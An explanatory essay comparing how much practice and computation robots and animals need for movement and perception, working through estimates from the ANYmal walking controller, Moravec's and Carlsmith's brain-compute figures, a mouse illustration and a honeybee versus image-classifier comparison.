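# Sample Efficiency and Compute Requirements for Animal-Level Movement and Manipulation in Robots

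## What is counted: computing power, training computation and practice

Robots can now do some of the walking, grasping and carrying that animals do. Research on sample efficiency and compute requirements compares how much practice and computation robots and animals needed to acquire these abilities.

A humanoid robot may need far more time than a foal to learn to walk. *Does the Reproductive Technique Affect Neonatal Health Parameters in Foals?* (Alonso, dos Santos and colleagues, 2026) reports that 53 newborn foals on Brazilian breeding farms took an average of 35.5 minutes to stand up, with a range of 10 to 71 minutes. Zador (2019) notes in *A critique of pure learning* that a colt walks within hours of birth. In the post *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning*, Figure, which builds the Figure 02 robot, describes a walking controller (the program that turns sensor readings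 into motor commands) that learned from years of simulated practice.

Both numbers omit relevant factors. Evolution had shaped the foal's nervous system before it was born. Figure's engineers rewarded the controller for resembling human walking, and the years of practice took only a few hours to simulate because thousands of virtual robots practised in parallel. Anyone comparing the two numbers has to decide which of these factors to count.

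The foal and the robot share some degree of sensorimotor competence: the ability to turn sensing into effective movement, such as walking, reaching and grasping, in varying conditions. No single scale measures this ability, so "animal-level" does not refer to a fixed standard. In *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022) proposed an "embodied Turing test", which an artificial animal passes if nobody can tell its behaviour from that of the living one. They pointed out that each species needs its own test, which might be building a dam for a beaver or jumping through trees for a squirrel. A claim to animal-level skill therefore needs to specify the task, the environment, the reliability (how often the machine succeeds) and the breadth (how many tasks and settings the same controller can handle).

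In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot, to cross rough ground. In simulation, their controller climbed steps of up to 20 centimetres nearly every time but could not climb slopes steeper than 25 degrees. The physical robot's map of the terrain was unreliable, so the team capped its commanded speed at 0.6 metres per second. One might reasonably compare it to a dog climbing stairs at that speed, but it does nothing except walk.

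### How a robot acquires a skill

In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trial and error. A reward formula scores what it does, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The formula for ANYmal had nine terms, which rewarded the robot for following the commanded velocity and penalised, among other things, collisions and abrupt joint movements.

Trial and error fails when a robot never succeeds, because there is nothing to reward. Understanding AI's *robot startups are trying everything* explains that a robot that starts with random movements may swing at a nail millions of times without driving it in. Imitation learning avoids this problem by training a controller to reproduce recorded demonstrations. At each moment of a recording, the model receives the camera images and the robot's state and predicts the next action. Training reduces the difference between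 this prediction and what the demonstrator did.

Many of these recordings come from teleoperation, the remote control of a robot by a person. The data fit the robot's body closely because that body produced them. But *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) lists three drawbacks: every hour of recording occupies both a robot and an operator, the operator often cannot feel what the gripper is touching, and only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

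Simulation-to-real transfer means training a controller in a physics simulator and running it on a physical robot. No simulator is exact, so engineers vary the simulated physics widely enough to cover the real robot's. Rudin and colleagues gave each simulated robot its own ground friction and pushed it every ten seconds. The approach has worked better for walking than for manipulation, where the details of friction and contact matter more and are harder to simulate.

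Pretraining is the first stage of training, on large and varied data, and adaptation is a short later stage that fits the model to one task or robot. A robot foundation model is a large model that is pretrained and then adapted to particular robots and tasks.

### Computation as a rate and as a total

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. Running a controller requires a certain number of FLOP every second, a rate written as FLOP/s, while training it requires a total number of FLOP, called its training compute.

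Suppose a walking controller is a neural network with 300,000 adjustable weights, a round number for illustration. Each decision takes about two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition, or 600,000 FLOP. At ANYmal's 50 decisions a second, the controller needs about 30 million FLOP/s.

Now for the training. Rudin and colleagues ran 4,096 simulated robots for 24 steps between updates and made 1,500 updates:

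4,096 × 24 × 1,500 ≈ 147 million steps

During training, each step takes one pass through the network to produce the robot's action. The method then goes over every batch of experience five times. A learning pass takes roughly three times as much computation as an acting pass, so this adds the equivalent of fifteen acting passes per step. Sixteen passes at 600,000 FLOP each, over 147 million steps, come to about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. Running the finished controller would take a year and a half of walking to use as much. The total excludes the physics simulation, which is the slowest part of gathering the experience.

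A modest chip can therefore run a controller that it could not have trained in a reasonable time. The same distinction between a rate and a total applies to animals. Estimates of a brain's computing power are rates, while estimates of the computation evolution needed to produce that brain are totals. A forecaster who uses either figure to estimate what an AI system needs is using a biological anchor, and has to specify which one.

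### What counts as practice

At 50 steps a second, ANYmal's 147 million steps are 819 hours of experience, or 34 days without a break. One graphics card ran them in less than 20 minutes. A person who is awake 16 hours a day has a waking year of 5,840 hours, so ANYmal's practice was about a seventh of a waking year.

Clock time is a poor guide to how much practice or computation training took. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025), Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues trained humanoids to walk in even less time, again with thousands of simulated robots at once. Their method keeps reusing old experience, whereas the one for ANYmal discards it after each update. They also found that more learning updates per simulated step usually shortened training, so extra computation got more out of the same experience. The 20 minutes of practice in *A Walk in the Park* (2022) were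 on a single physical robot, which is some 2,500 times fewer robot-hours than ANYmal had. The tasks differed, however, and an hour on hardware costs more than an hour in simulation, partly because real machinery wears out, as *Experience-Efficient Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Pre-Training* (2025) points out.

Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a stated level of performance. This definition leaves open what a sample is. An hour of practice at 50 decisions a second is 180,000 samples if each decision counts as one, 360 if each ten-second grasp attempt does, and one if each hour does.

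Researchers measure practice in different units. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) counts steps, and reports that pretraining on expert demonstrations cut the number needed by an average of 86.1% on tasks that a learner without pretraining could also master. *Latent Action Pretraining Through World Modeling* (2025) counts demonstrations. With 50 of them, a controller that had first learned from videos of people succeeded 88.0% of the time on a benchmark of long manipulation tasks, against 70.5% for one that started from scratch. With five, the pretrained controller succeeded 46.0% of the time. Putting these results on one scale requires knowing how many steps a demonstration contains, and even then the steps may not be equivalent.

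Changing the unit being counted can make the numbers look much more impressive. The chip maker NVIDIA reports an estimate by the start-up Skild AI that showing its model one short video can be as useful as about 380 hands-on training examples, which a person might need 50 to 100 hours to collect. Skild AI is assessing its own product, and even if the estimate is right, one video is enough only because of the model's earlier training.

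Prior knowledge can matter more than the choice of unit. Understanding AI describes a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot took 50 hours of training to learn to hammer a nail, even with rewards for partial progress. Given 25 human demonstrations, it took about six hours. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) similarly reports that pretraining on up to 5,000 hours of first-person video gave a robot controller stronger generalisation with half the robot demonstrations. The controller became more sample-efficient if only the robot demonstrations count, but the video was extra experience, equivalent to most of a year of waking time. Both descriptions are correct, though the first alone understates the experience needed to learn the skill.

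### Evolution, a lifetime and a single task

The same question about what came before applies to the foal's 35 minutes. Zador describes animals as the product of two nested loops of optimisation, with evolution over generations as the outer loop and learning within an individual's life as the inner one. An evolved prior is whatever structure or behaviour an animal has through its genes before it learns from its own experience. Lifetime learning is what it adds from that experience. Coping with one new task or one sudden change happens on a still shorter timescale within a lifetime. *LocoFormer* (2025), which presents one controller for many legged and wheeled robots, describes this kind of adaptation as reaching high performance from a few examples.

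In machines, the rough counterpart of evolution is design search, in which engineers or an automated procedure try out network structures, reward formulas and learning settings and keep those that learn well. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) describes algorithms of this kind, in which an outer loop tunes the starting point and often the settings that govern learning, and discards what each inner round learned. Pretraining corresponds roughly to a lifetime of learning, and adaptation to learning the new task.

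Skild AI's *The case for an omni-bodied robot brain* (2025) shows how much the practice a controller gets in training can differ from the practice it needs to adapt to a new body. The company trained one controller on 100,000 simulated robot bodies over, by its own estimate, a thousand years of simulated time. When engineers cut the lower legs off a real four-legged robot of a type absent from the training data, the controller struggled for seven or eight seconds before finding a new way to walk.

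An outer loop can also use a lot of computation that the final count leaves out. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025) evolved small neural networks on a task of matching items to their attributes. Each network trained briefly and was selected to reproduce based on its score after training, but its offspring inherited its weights from before training, with some random noise. After 4,000 generations, the networks were still no better at the task before training, but they learned it in 148 rounds, compared with 1,597 for a network with no such ancestry. The 148 rounds do not include the training done over those 4,000 generations. The task did not involve movement, so the experiment supports the general idea that evolution can speed up learning but gives no estimate of how much it did so for the foal.

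How well the counterparts match is disputed. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told Patel that pretraining is "crappy evolution", a practical way to reach a starting point for further learning. This would pair pretraining with evolution rather than with a lifetime. Patel objected that evolution gives animals a way of finding knowledge, while pretraining gives a model the knowledge itself. Karpathy replied that pretraining does both. Zador's reservation is that a pretrained network passes on most or all of its connections, whereas an animal inherits only what fits in its genome, which holds far less information than the brain's connections. He calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope goes further and calls the evolution of human abilities a bad analogy for how AI systems gain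 theirs.

Patel and Zador seem right that pretraining is a poor copy of evolution, at least in its mechanism. That difference matters less when counting how much training a robot needed. Whichever comparison one prefers, the robot that recovered in eight seconds had already trained for a thousand simulated years, and omitting them would understate the training behind its recovery.

### Four quantities

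Comparing a foal with ANYmal, or either with a robot arm, requires four quantities. The first is practice, the amount of experience, given with its unit and whether it took place in simulation or on a real body. The second and third are the computation needed to run the controller, in FLOP/s, and to train it, in FLOP. The fourth is prior knowledge, which covers everything the learner had at the outset, whether from genes, pretraining or engineers. ANYmal's prior knowledge, which is easy to overlook, included a model of its own motors and a course of terrain that got harder as it improved, as well as the nine-term reward.

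Breadth of skill is the range of tasks, objects and places that one controller can handle, including those that were not in its training data (transfer). It is the quantity people are most likely to omit when they quote a short training time. Rudin and colleagues applied their training method to several other robots, but had to train again for each one. Skild AI's controller could walk in robot bodies it had not trained on, after roughly ten thousand times as much simulated practice.

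## The retina and the mouse: how much an animal brain computes

A small walking controller for a robot like ANYmal needs about 30 million FLOP/s. Neurons do not do floating-point arithmetic, so the equivalent figure for an animal is the speed of a computer that could do its brain's work. Researchers infer that speed from things they can measure, such as the number of cells. Estimates for the human brain run from about 10¹² FLOP/s to 10²⁵ and beyond, mostly because researchers disagree about how much of the biology a computer would have to copy.

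### From the eye to the whole brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec took up this question in the 1970s because his computer was too slow. He was programming a vehicle at Stanford to avoid obstacles using a television camera, and the program took several minutes to process each picture. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) compared the computer with human vision. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated the eye's output as a picture of a million points, updated ten times a second. He assumed that one layer of neurons performs one simple operation on the whole picture, such as finding edges, and that the visual cortex is a thousand times as thick as such a layer. Human vision would then perform 10,000 of these operations a second. The PDP-10, then the standard computer in AI laboratories, took 160 seconds to perform one.

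By that estimate, human vision was equivalent to 1.6 million PDP-10s. Moravec reduced this to 100,000 because a programmable computer can skip operations that are unnecessary for a particular picture. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978) gives a cruder estimate for the whole nervous system. If each of 40 billion neurons can switch between firing and silent a thousand times a second, they amount to 40 trillion bits a second, or roughly a million PDP-10s.

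He later turned to the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because its job was relatively well understood and robot vision programs already did something similar. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, sets out the calculation. Each of the million fibres leaving the retina reports a difference in light, either across a small patch of the picture or over time, which amounts to detecting an edge or a movement. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection, and the retina seems to process about ten pictures a second:

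100 instructions × 1,000,000 detections × 10 pictures a second = 10⁹ instructions a second

Moravec wrote this as 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). He estimated that the brain is about 100,000 times the size of the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS for the whole brain. The table converts his successive figures to FLOP/s by counting one instruction as one FLOP and assuming a PDP-10 runs a million instructions per second.

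| Date | Basis of the estimate | Moravec's figure | Approximate FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Picture operations, visual system only | 100,000 PDP-10s | 10¹¹ |
| 1978 | Switching neurons, whole nervous system | 40 × 10¹² bits per second, about a million PDP-10s | 10¹² |
| Mid-1980s | Retina, scaled up by number of neurons | 10 trillion operations per second | 10¹³ |
| 1998 | Retina, scaled up by volume | 100 million MIPS | 10¹⁴ |

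The last tenfold rise came when Moravec switched from scaling by neuron count to scaling by volume. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he explains that he did this because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. His 1998 paper puts 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, a ratio of only 1,000, so scaling by neurons would have given 10¹² FLOP/s. The volume ratio is also approximate. He describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, and a sheet with exactly those dimensions would fit into the brain about 30,000 times, not 100,000.

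Moravec used chess to check his estimate for the brain. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed moves at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a machine ten times slower would have fitted just as well with a fraction of one three-hundredth. Moravec himself called the step from retina to brain a "risky extrapolation" in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000).

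### Carlsmith's estimates for the human brain

The grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy published a much broader investigation as part of its work on when advanced AI might arrive. Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* and compared four methods of estimating the answer.

Carlsmith puts most weight on the "mechanistic method", which adds up the computation needed to model the brain's parts. A human brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions through which one neuron's electrical pulse, or spike, affects the next neuron. He assumes each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, so between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes cross synapses every second. The simplest model treats each crossing as a single addition, or 1 FLOP, which raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an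 amount that depends on the synapse. Allowing up to 100 FLOP per crossing for complications gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The computer also must compute when each neuron fires. This takes about 100 FLOP/s per neuron if the simple units of an artificial neural network are accurate enough, and about a million with the Hodgkin-Huxley model, a set of equations for the currents through a cell's membrane. For 10¹¹ neurons, the total is again between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks learning plausibly fits within the same range, and that other kinds of signalling in the brain add little.

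Moravec's "functional method" estimates the brain's computation by finding a part whose job a computer can already do and scaling up the computation used. In his summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), Carlsmith objects that the retina does much more than detect edges and motion. It can also anticipate movement, signal that something expected has failed to appear, and adapt to different levels of light. Neural networks that predict the firing of retinal cells suggest 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina alone, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure. The brain is equivalent to between 10³ and 10⁶ retinas, depending on whether one scales by volume, neurons, energy use or something else, so these networks imply 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith gives these estimates little weight because the networks may well use far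 more computation than the job requires.

Carlsmith also estimated the whole brain's computation from the visual cortex. The image classifier EfficientNet-B2 takes about 10⁹ FLOP to label a picture, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at ten pictures a second. If labelling pictures occupies 1% of the visual cortex, and fully matching people at it would take 100 times as much computation as the classifier uses, the estimate for the whole brain is 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. He calls both assumptions "very made-up", and other values he considers reasonable give estimates from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

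Carlsmith's "limit method" uses physics to set a rough upper bound on the brain's computation. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts, and erasing bits as ordinary arithmetic does, could perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. This bound is not strict, because the brain may compute in a way that erases fewer bits. The "communication method" compares how fast signals move around a brain and around a computer. One such estimate gives 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but Carlsmith reports it without having checked it.

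Carlsmith thinks that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He is a philosopher by training, and he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures. An amount that is enough may also be well above the minimum. Carlsmith compares his approach to counting the bricks in an old bridge to find out whether he has enough to build another, when a better design might need far fewer.

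Much higher figures are usually for emulating a brain in detail rather than matching what it can do. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists emulation estimates that Sandberg and Bostrom made in 2008: 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons, 10²² with the neurons' detailed electrical behaviour, and 10²⁵ with their chemistry. Moravec had conceded in *Ripples and Puddles* (2000) that copying the brain at a finer grain would take more computing, "maybe a lot". His own figure is lower because he assumed efficient programs that do the job of a large group of neurons without modelling each one. It allows only 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, which he thought too few to simulate one.

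Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish emulation, which has to reproduce the internal processes that produce a brain's output, from simulation, which only has to match the output. A robot that needs to walk like a mouse only has to match the output, so the emulation figures are a poor guide to what it requires. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it unresolved which biological details an emulation needs. They also report that the main hardware limits on simulating a mammal's brain are now memory and the speed of connections between chips, rather than processing power. At one byte per synapse, a human brain with 10¹⁴ synapses would fill 100 terabytes, more than a thousand times the memory of an H100, a graphics chip that performs around 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. An H100 can therefore match Carlsmith's best guess for speed but has far too little memory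 to hold the network.

### From a rate to a lifetime: a person and a mouse

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, estimates the human brain's compute by multiplying its number of synapses by how often each one fires, counting every firing as one operation. With 10¹⁴ synapses firing between 1 and 100 times a second, the brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. A person has lived for about a billion seconds by the age of 30, so the total by then is 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Erdil treats this total as the brain's training compute because of the genomic bottleneck.

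The upper end of Erdil's range of firing rates, an average of 100 spikes a second, looks impossible. Carlsmith cites a calculation by Lennie that an average of 1.8 spikes a second per neuron in the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and that 13 a second would use more than the whole body does. At Carlsmith's rates of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, Erdil's 10¹⁴ synapses would perform 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and the total by age 30 would fall to between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP.

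The same rule can be applied to a mouse. What follows is an illustration of the rule rather than a published estimate, and it keeps Erdil's firing rates to begin with:

70 million neurons × 1,000 to 10,000 synapses × 1 to 100 firings a second ≈ 7 × 10¹⁰ to 7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s

60 days to maturity × 86,400 seconds a day ≈ 5.2 million seconds

Total by maturity ≈ 4 × 10¹⁷ to 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP

The neuron count is the most reliable number in the estimate and is unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of two. The range for synapses per neuron comes from textbook figures for human neurons. An average near the top of that range seems too high for a mouse, because more than half of a mouse's neurons are tiny cells in the cerebellum that receive only a handful of inputs each. Sixty days is roughly when a mouse becomes an adult, but mice are running about by three weeks, and counting only to that age would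 cut the total by a factor of three.

The estimate depends most on the firing rate. Carlsmith cites a survey of recordings from rats in which almost all the rates were below 10 firings a second, and recordings tend to favor more active cells. At 0.1 to 1 firings a second, the mouse's total drops to between 4 × 10¹⁶ and 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The lower half of the original range is therefore much more plausible than the upper half.

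Moravec's estimates, which do not rely on counting synapses, support the same conclusion. In 2000 he estimated that the gram of tissue in a rat's brain computes at 50,000 MIPS, or 5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, and he described a robot with 100,000 MIPS as "mouselike". The labels are loose, since a mouse has a smaller brain than a rat, but both figures are near the bottom of the synapse-counting range.

Even the lowest of these totals for the mouse is nearly 30 times ANYmal's training compute of about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. The two figures measure somewhat different things. The mouse's total includes everything its brain did for 60 days, awake and asleep, whether or not it learned anything, but leaves out its evolved prior.

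### Objections to counting synapses

Counting one operation per firing assumes that a synapse only nudges its neuron's voltage up or down. Real neurons receive most of their inputs on branching fibres called dendrites, where signals can strengthen or weaken one another before they reach the cell body. Beniaguev and colleagues, whose work Carlsmith discusses, trained artificial networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, the output of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron. Their 2020 preprint describes a network of seven layers, and the published 2021 version gives a range of five to eight. When they removed the effect of one type of receptor from the model neuron, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

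Carlsmith calculates that the seven-layer network uses about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. The model neuron has 1,278 inputs, so this is about 16 million FLOP/s per synapse, compared with 1 to 100 under Erdil's rule. If every neuron needed such a network, the human brain would require 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, and the mouse's total would rise to about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is within Erdil's range for a 30-year-old person.

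There are good reasons not to go that far. Beniaguev and colleagues say that a much smaller network might do the same job, and theirs had to reproduce the exact timing of spikes, which behaviour may not depend on. Predicting a system can also take far more computation than the system performs. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to forecast but cannot do what a supercomputer does. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a more direct test, teaching a living neuron to recognise handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the higher figures.

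Dario Amodei, who was then advising Open Philanthropy, argued that dendrites add much less. If each addition takes 1 FLOP and determining whether the neuron fires takes 10, a neuron with 1,000 inputs needs 1,010 FLOP per update. If the inputs are divided among ten branches, and each branch does a similar 10-FLOP computation before passing on a result, the total rises only to 1,120 FLOP. A dendritic tree cannot have more branching points than inputs, so the total can grow only about elevenfold, however elaborate the dendrites are.

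This limit applies to a model that updates every input at every time step, whereas Erdil and Carlsmith count computation only when a spike arrives. If the branches need updating every millisecond even when no spike arrives, 100 or 1,000 branches per neuron could multiply the total by a similar factor. Dendrites therefore probably raise the true figure, but a factor of 1,000 is easier to defend than the factor of about a million implied by the seven-layer network.

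Other evidence suggests that the rule overestimates the computation needed. Carlsmith describes a neuron that helps locusts jump clear of approaching objects. Its dendrites and cell body seem to carry out a logarithm, a multiplication and an addition, which a program could do directly in a few steps. In crabs and their relatives, about 30 neurons produce the rhythm that drives the stomach muscles, and very different synapse strengths produce nearly the same rhythm. A machine could presumably generate that rhythm without modelling any neurons. Both circuits control movement, which is more relevant to robots than most of what the cortex does. But they may be unusually simple, which would explain why scientists understand them so well.

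Neurons are also slow. In 1978 Moravec assumed that a neuron could change state about once a millisecond, whereas a standard logic gate switched in about ten nanoseconds, 100,000 times faster. At that speed, an animal that has to react within a tenth of a second has time for at most a hundred consecutive neural steps. Its brain must therefore do most of its work in parallel, with separate tissue for each part of the image, while a chip can process the parts one after another in the same circuit.

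That reduces the hardware a machine needs. It does not necessarily reduce the arithmetic, since one circuit that handles a thousand patches in turn does as many operations as a thousand circuits that handle one each. The arithmetic shrinks only where a fast machine can use an early result to skip the remaining operations, as Moravec assumed when he cut his 1976 figure. His retina calculation already allows for such savings, because it starts from what an efficient program needs. Erdil's rule counts every firing, so it will overstate the requirement wherever those savings are possible.

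Having enough FLOP/s does not produce the skill either. John McCarthy, who was Moravec's adviser, wrote in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) that the AI methods of the day might fail to reach human-level vision even with a billion times the processing power. Erdil argues that the leading AI systems of 2024 used at least as much computation as a human brain and far more data, so the brain must have better algorithms for the tasks those systems did badly. He expects the brain's advantage to be greatest in perception and movement, which natural selection has refined the longest. If he is right, a robot with a mouse's FLOP/s could still move much worse than a mouse.

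Finally, a brain uses the same tissue for many tasks. Even the visual cortex takes part in movement, prediction and learning, so Carlsmith had to guess what share of it recognises objects. A mouse's 70 million neurons handle smell, feeding, fear and navigation as well as walking, and nobody knows what share is used for walking. If it were 1%, Erdil's rule would give at least 7 × 10⁸ FLOP/s for walking, about 20 times what the small robot controller uses. At 0.04%, the two would be equal.

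## The honeybee: learning new images from a few examples

One way around the problem of shared brain tissue is to compare how much computation an animal and a machine use on a single task that both can do. *How does bee learning compare with machine learning?* (Shor, 2021) makes this comparison for honeybees and an image classifier. Shor, then an intern at Open Philanthropy, was checking the forecaster Ajeya Cotra's claim that computer vision models were about as capable as bees at visual tasks and used a similar amount of computation.

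Shor chose few-shot classification, in which the learner gets a few labelled pictures from each of several categories and must then sort new pictures into those categories. With n categories and k examples of each, the task is called "n-way k-shot", so two pictures each of cats, lambs and pigs make a three-way two-shot task. To do well, a learner must either pick up new tasks efficiently or apply what it already knows, and Shor thought this would matter for advanced AI.

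The task also had to be fair to the animal. A person uses a few quadrillion times more computation than a desktop computer to add two numbers, but evolution never selected people for arithmetic. A task that evolution did select for can favor the animal, which may have inborn knowledge that nobody can measure. Shor thought sorting photographs fell somewhere in between, but she chose it mainly because researchers had already tested both bees and machines on it.

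### Four pictures at the end of a maze

The bee results come from an experiment that Zhang and colleagues published in 2004. A bee entered the first of three chambers and saw a sample picture on the far wall. It flew through a hole in the picture into the second chamber. From there it could see four more pictures through a transparent wall, at the back of the third chamber. Each had a tube in the middle, and the tube in the matching picture led to sugar water. The first tube the bee landed on counted as its choice.

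The training pictures showed a star-shaped flower, a round flower, a plant stem and a landscape. One of the four choices was always identical to the sample. The experimenters changed the sample and shuffled the choices every ten minutes, so remembering a location did not help. After about 80 rewarded visits each, the bees chose the identical picture 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They did just as well on two sets of new pictures, so they had learned to match pictures in general.

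In a harder test, the sample was a training picture but all four choices came from another set, so the bee had to find a different picture of the same kind. Without training on this task, the bees chose correctly about 60% of the time, even with pictures they had never seen. Shor treats this as four-way one-shot classification, since the sample is the bee's one example of the category.

Smell does not explain the result, because the bees chose at random when all four pictures were the same, although only one had sugar behind it. Prior knowledge is harder to rule out. Flowers and landscapes matter to a foraging bee, and the experiment could not show whether the categories were inborn. Shor doubts that such knowledge helped much, because the bees did no better on flowers than on the other pictures.

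A score of 60% is low for finding an identical picture. Shor attributes it to the viewing distance. She estimates that a bee's eye has a resolution of about 100 × 100 pixels, and that each picture at the back of the maze covered only about 20 × 20 of those pixels.

### The machine's version of the task

For the machine, Shor used a model from *Meta-Learning with Differentiable Convex Optimization* (Lee, Maji and colleagues, 2019). A neural network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a simple classifier, fitted anew for each task, uses the labelled examples to draw boundaries between the categories. Training used thousands of small classification tasks. After each batch of tasks, the training procedure adjusted the network so that a classifier fitted to a few examples would do better on other pictures from the same categories.

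Lee and colleagues tested the model on CIFAR-FS, a collection of 32 × 32-pixel photographs, using categories it had not trained on. With five categories and one example of each, it was right 72.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Shor estimated that the bees' 60% on a four-way task would correspond to about 55% on a five-way task, since choosing among five is harder. She picked this model because it had the lowest accuracy on the leaderboard she consulted, which made it the closest to the bees' accuracy.

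The model needed far more practice than the bees. The version that reached 72.8% trained on 21,000 tasks, drawn from 80 categories with 600 photographs each. The bees had about 80 rewarded visits and four training pictures. If each visit counts as a task, the model needed roughly 260 times as many tasks. But it started with random weights, whereas the bees had evolved visual systems and some prior visual experience.

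### The computation behind one choice

Shor estimated the bee's computation with Carlsmith's mechanistic method, taking values from the middle of his ranges and assuming that bee neurons work like human ones. A bee has about a million neurons and a billion synapses:

Synapses: 10⁹ × 0.3 firings a second × 10 FLOP = 3 × 10⁹ FLOP/s

Neurons: 10⁶ × 10⁴ FLOP/s each = 10¹⁰ FLOP/s

Whole brain: about 1.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s

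She counted only a third of this, 4 × 10⁹ FLOP/s, because about a third of the neurons are in the mushroom bodies, the parts of the brain most involved in learning and, as she understood it, in vision. She used the length of a visit as an upper limit on the time a choice takes. About ten bees made two visits each in ten minutes, or 30 seconds a visit, and she guessed that choosing took five of those seconds. One choice then requires 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP.

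For the model, she started from a similar network, ResNet-18, which needs about 5 × 10⁸ FLOP for a picture of 112 × 112 pixels. She scaled this down for a network with 12 layers instead of 18 and for the smaller pictures:

5 × 10⁸ × (12 ÷ 18) × (32 ÷ 112)² ≈ 3 × 10⁷ FLOP

Shor's own figure is 2 × 10⁷, partly because her formula mistakenly has 122 in place of 112, though the error makes little difference. Dividing the bee's 2 × 10¹⁰ by this figure gives her main result, that the model used about 1,000 times less computation than the bee.

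The scaling itself causes a larger error. ResNet-18 shrinks a picture before most of its layers process it, while the model's network starts with the picture at full size and has wider layers. Shor wrote that a direct count would probably be more accurate but that she did not know how to do one. The published layer widths are enough for an approximate count. The network applies each weight once at every position in the picture, using two FLOP each time.

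| Block of layers | Positions | Weights | FLOP per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 32 × 32 | 75,000 | 1.5 × 10⁸ |
| Second | 16 × 16 | 553,000 | 2.8 × 10⁸ |
| Third | 8 × 8 | 2.3 million | 2.9 × 10⁸ |
| Fourth | 4 × 4 | 9.2 million | 2.9 × 10⁸ |
| Total | | 12 million | 10⁹ |

This is about 50 times Shor's figure, and it reduces the bee's disadvantage from 1,000-fold to about 20-fold.

However, this network is more accurate than the bees. Lee and colleagues also list an older, much smaller network, with four layers, that scored 55.5%, almost the same as Shor's estimate for bees on a five-way task. By the same kind of count, it uses about 3 × 10⁷ FLOP per picture, about 700 times less than the bee. Shor's ratio is therefore roughly right for a network that matches the bees' accuracy, but not for the one she chose. A bee in the maze also has five pictures to look at, the sample and the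 four choices. If the small network had to process all five each time, the ratio would fall to about 140.

The bee's compute is much less certain than the networks'. Under Carlsmith's full ranges, one choice could take the bee anywhere from 3 × 10⁸ to 2 × 10¹² FLOP. The small network uses less compute than the bee across that whole range, but the larger one does not.

These figures cover the computation for making a choice, but not for learning how to make it. One reader of Shor's post objected that most of the computation in machine learning goes into training. The model trained on 21,000 tasks of 55 pictures each. Training on a picture takes about three times as much computation as classifying it, which brings the total to about 3.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, two and a half times what ANYmal's walking controller needed. At Shor's rate, a bee's whole brain would do as much computation as the model's training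 in about three days, so including training largely removes the model's advantage.

### From a bee to a forecast

Cotra used the human brain to estimate how much computation a "transformative" AI model, one with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution, would need. Shor tried applying the bee ratio to that estimate. If machines need a thousandth of the computation that brains use, the human range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s becomes 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁴. This change alone moved the median date in Cotra's forecasting model from about 2050 to about 2035.

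Shor recommended moving it only to 2045, because Carlsmith's brain estimates are uncertain by a factor of about a hundred and because she thought the comparison was unfair to the bees. The model's designers had optimised it for few-shot classification, while the bees had neither evolved for the task nor trained on it.

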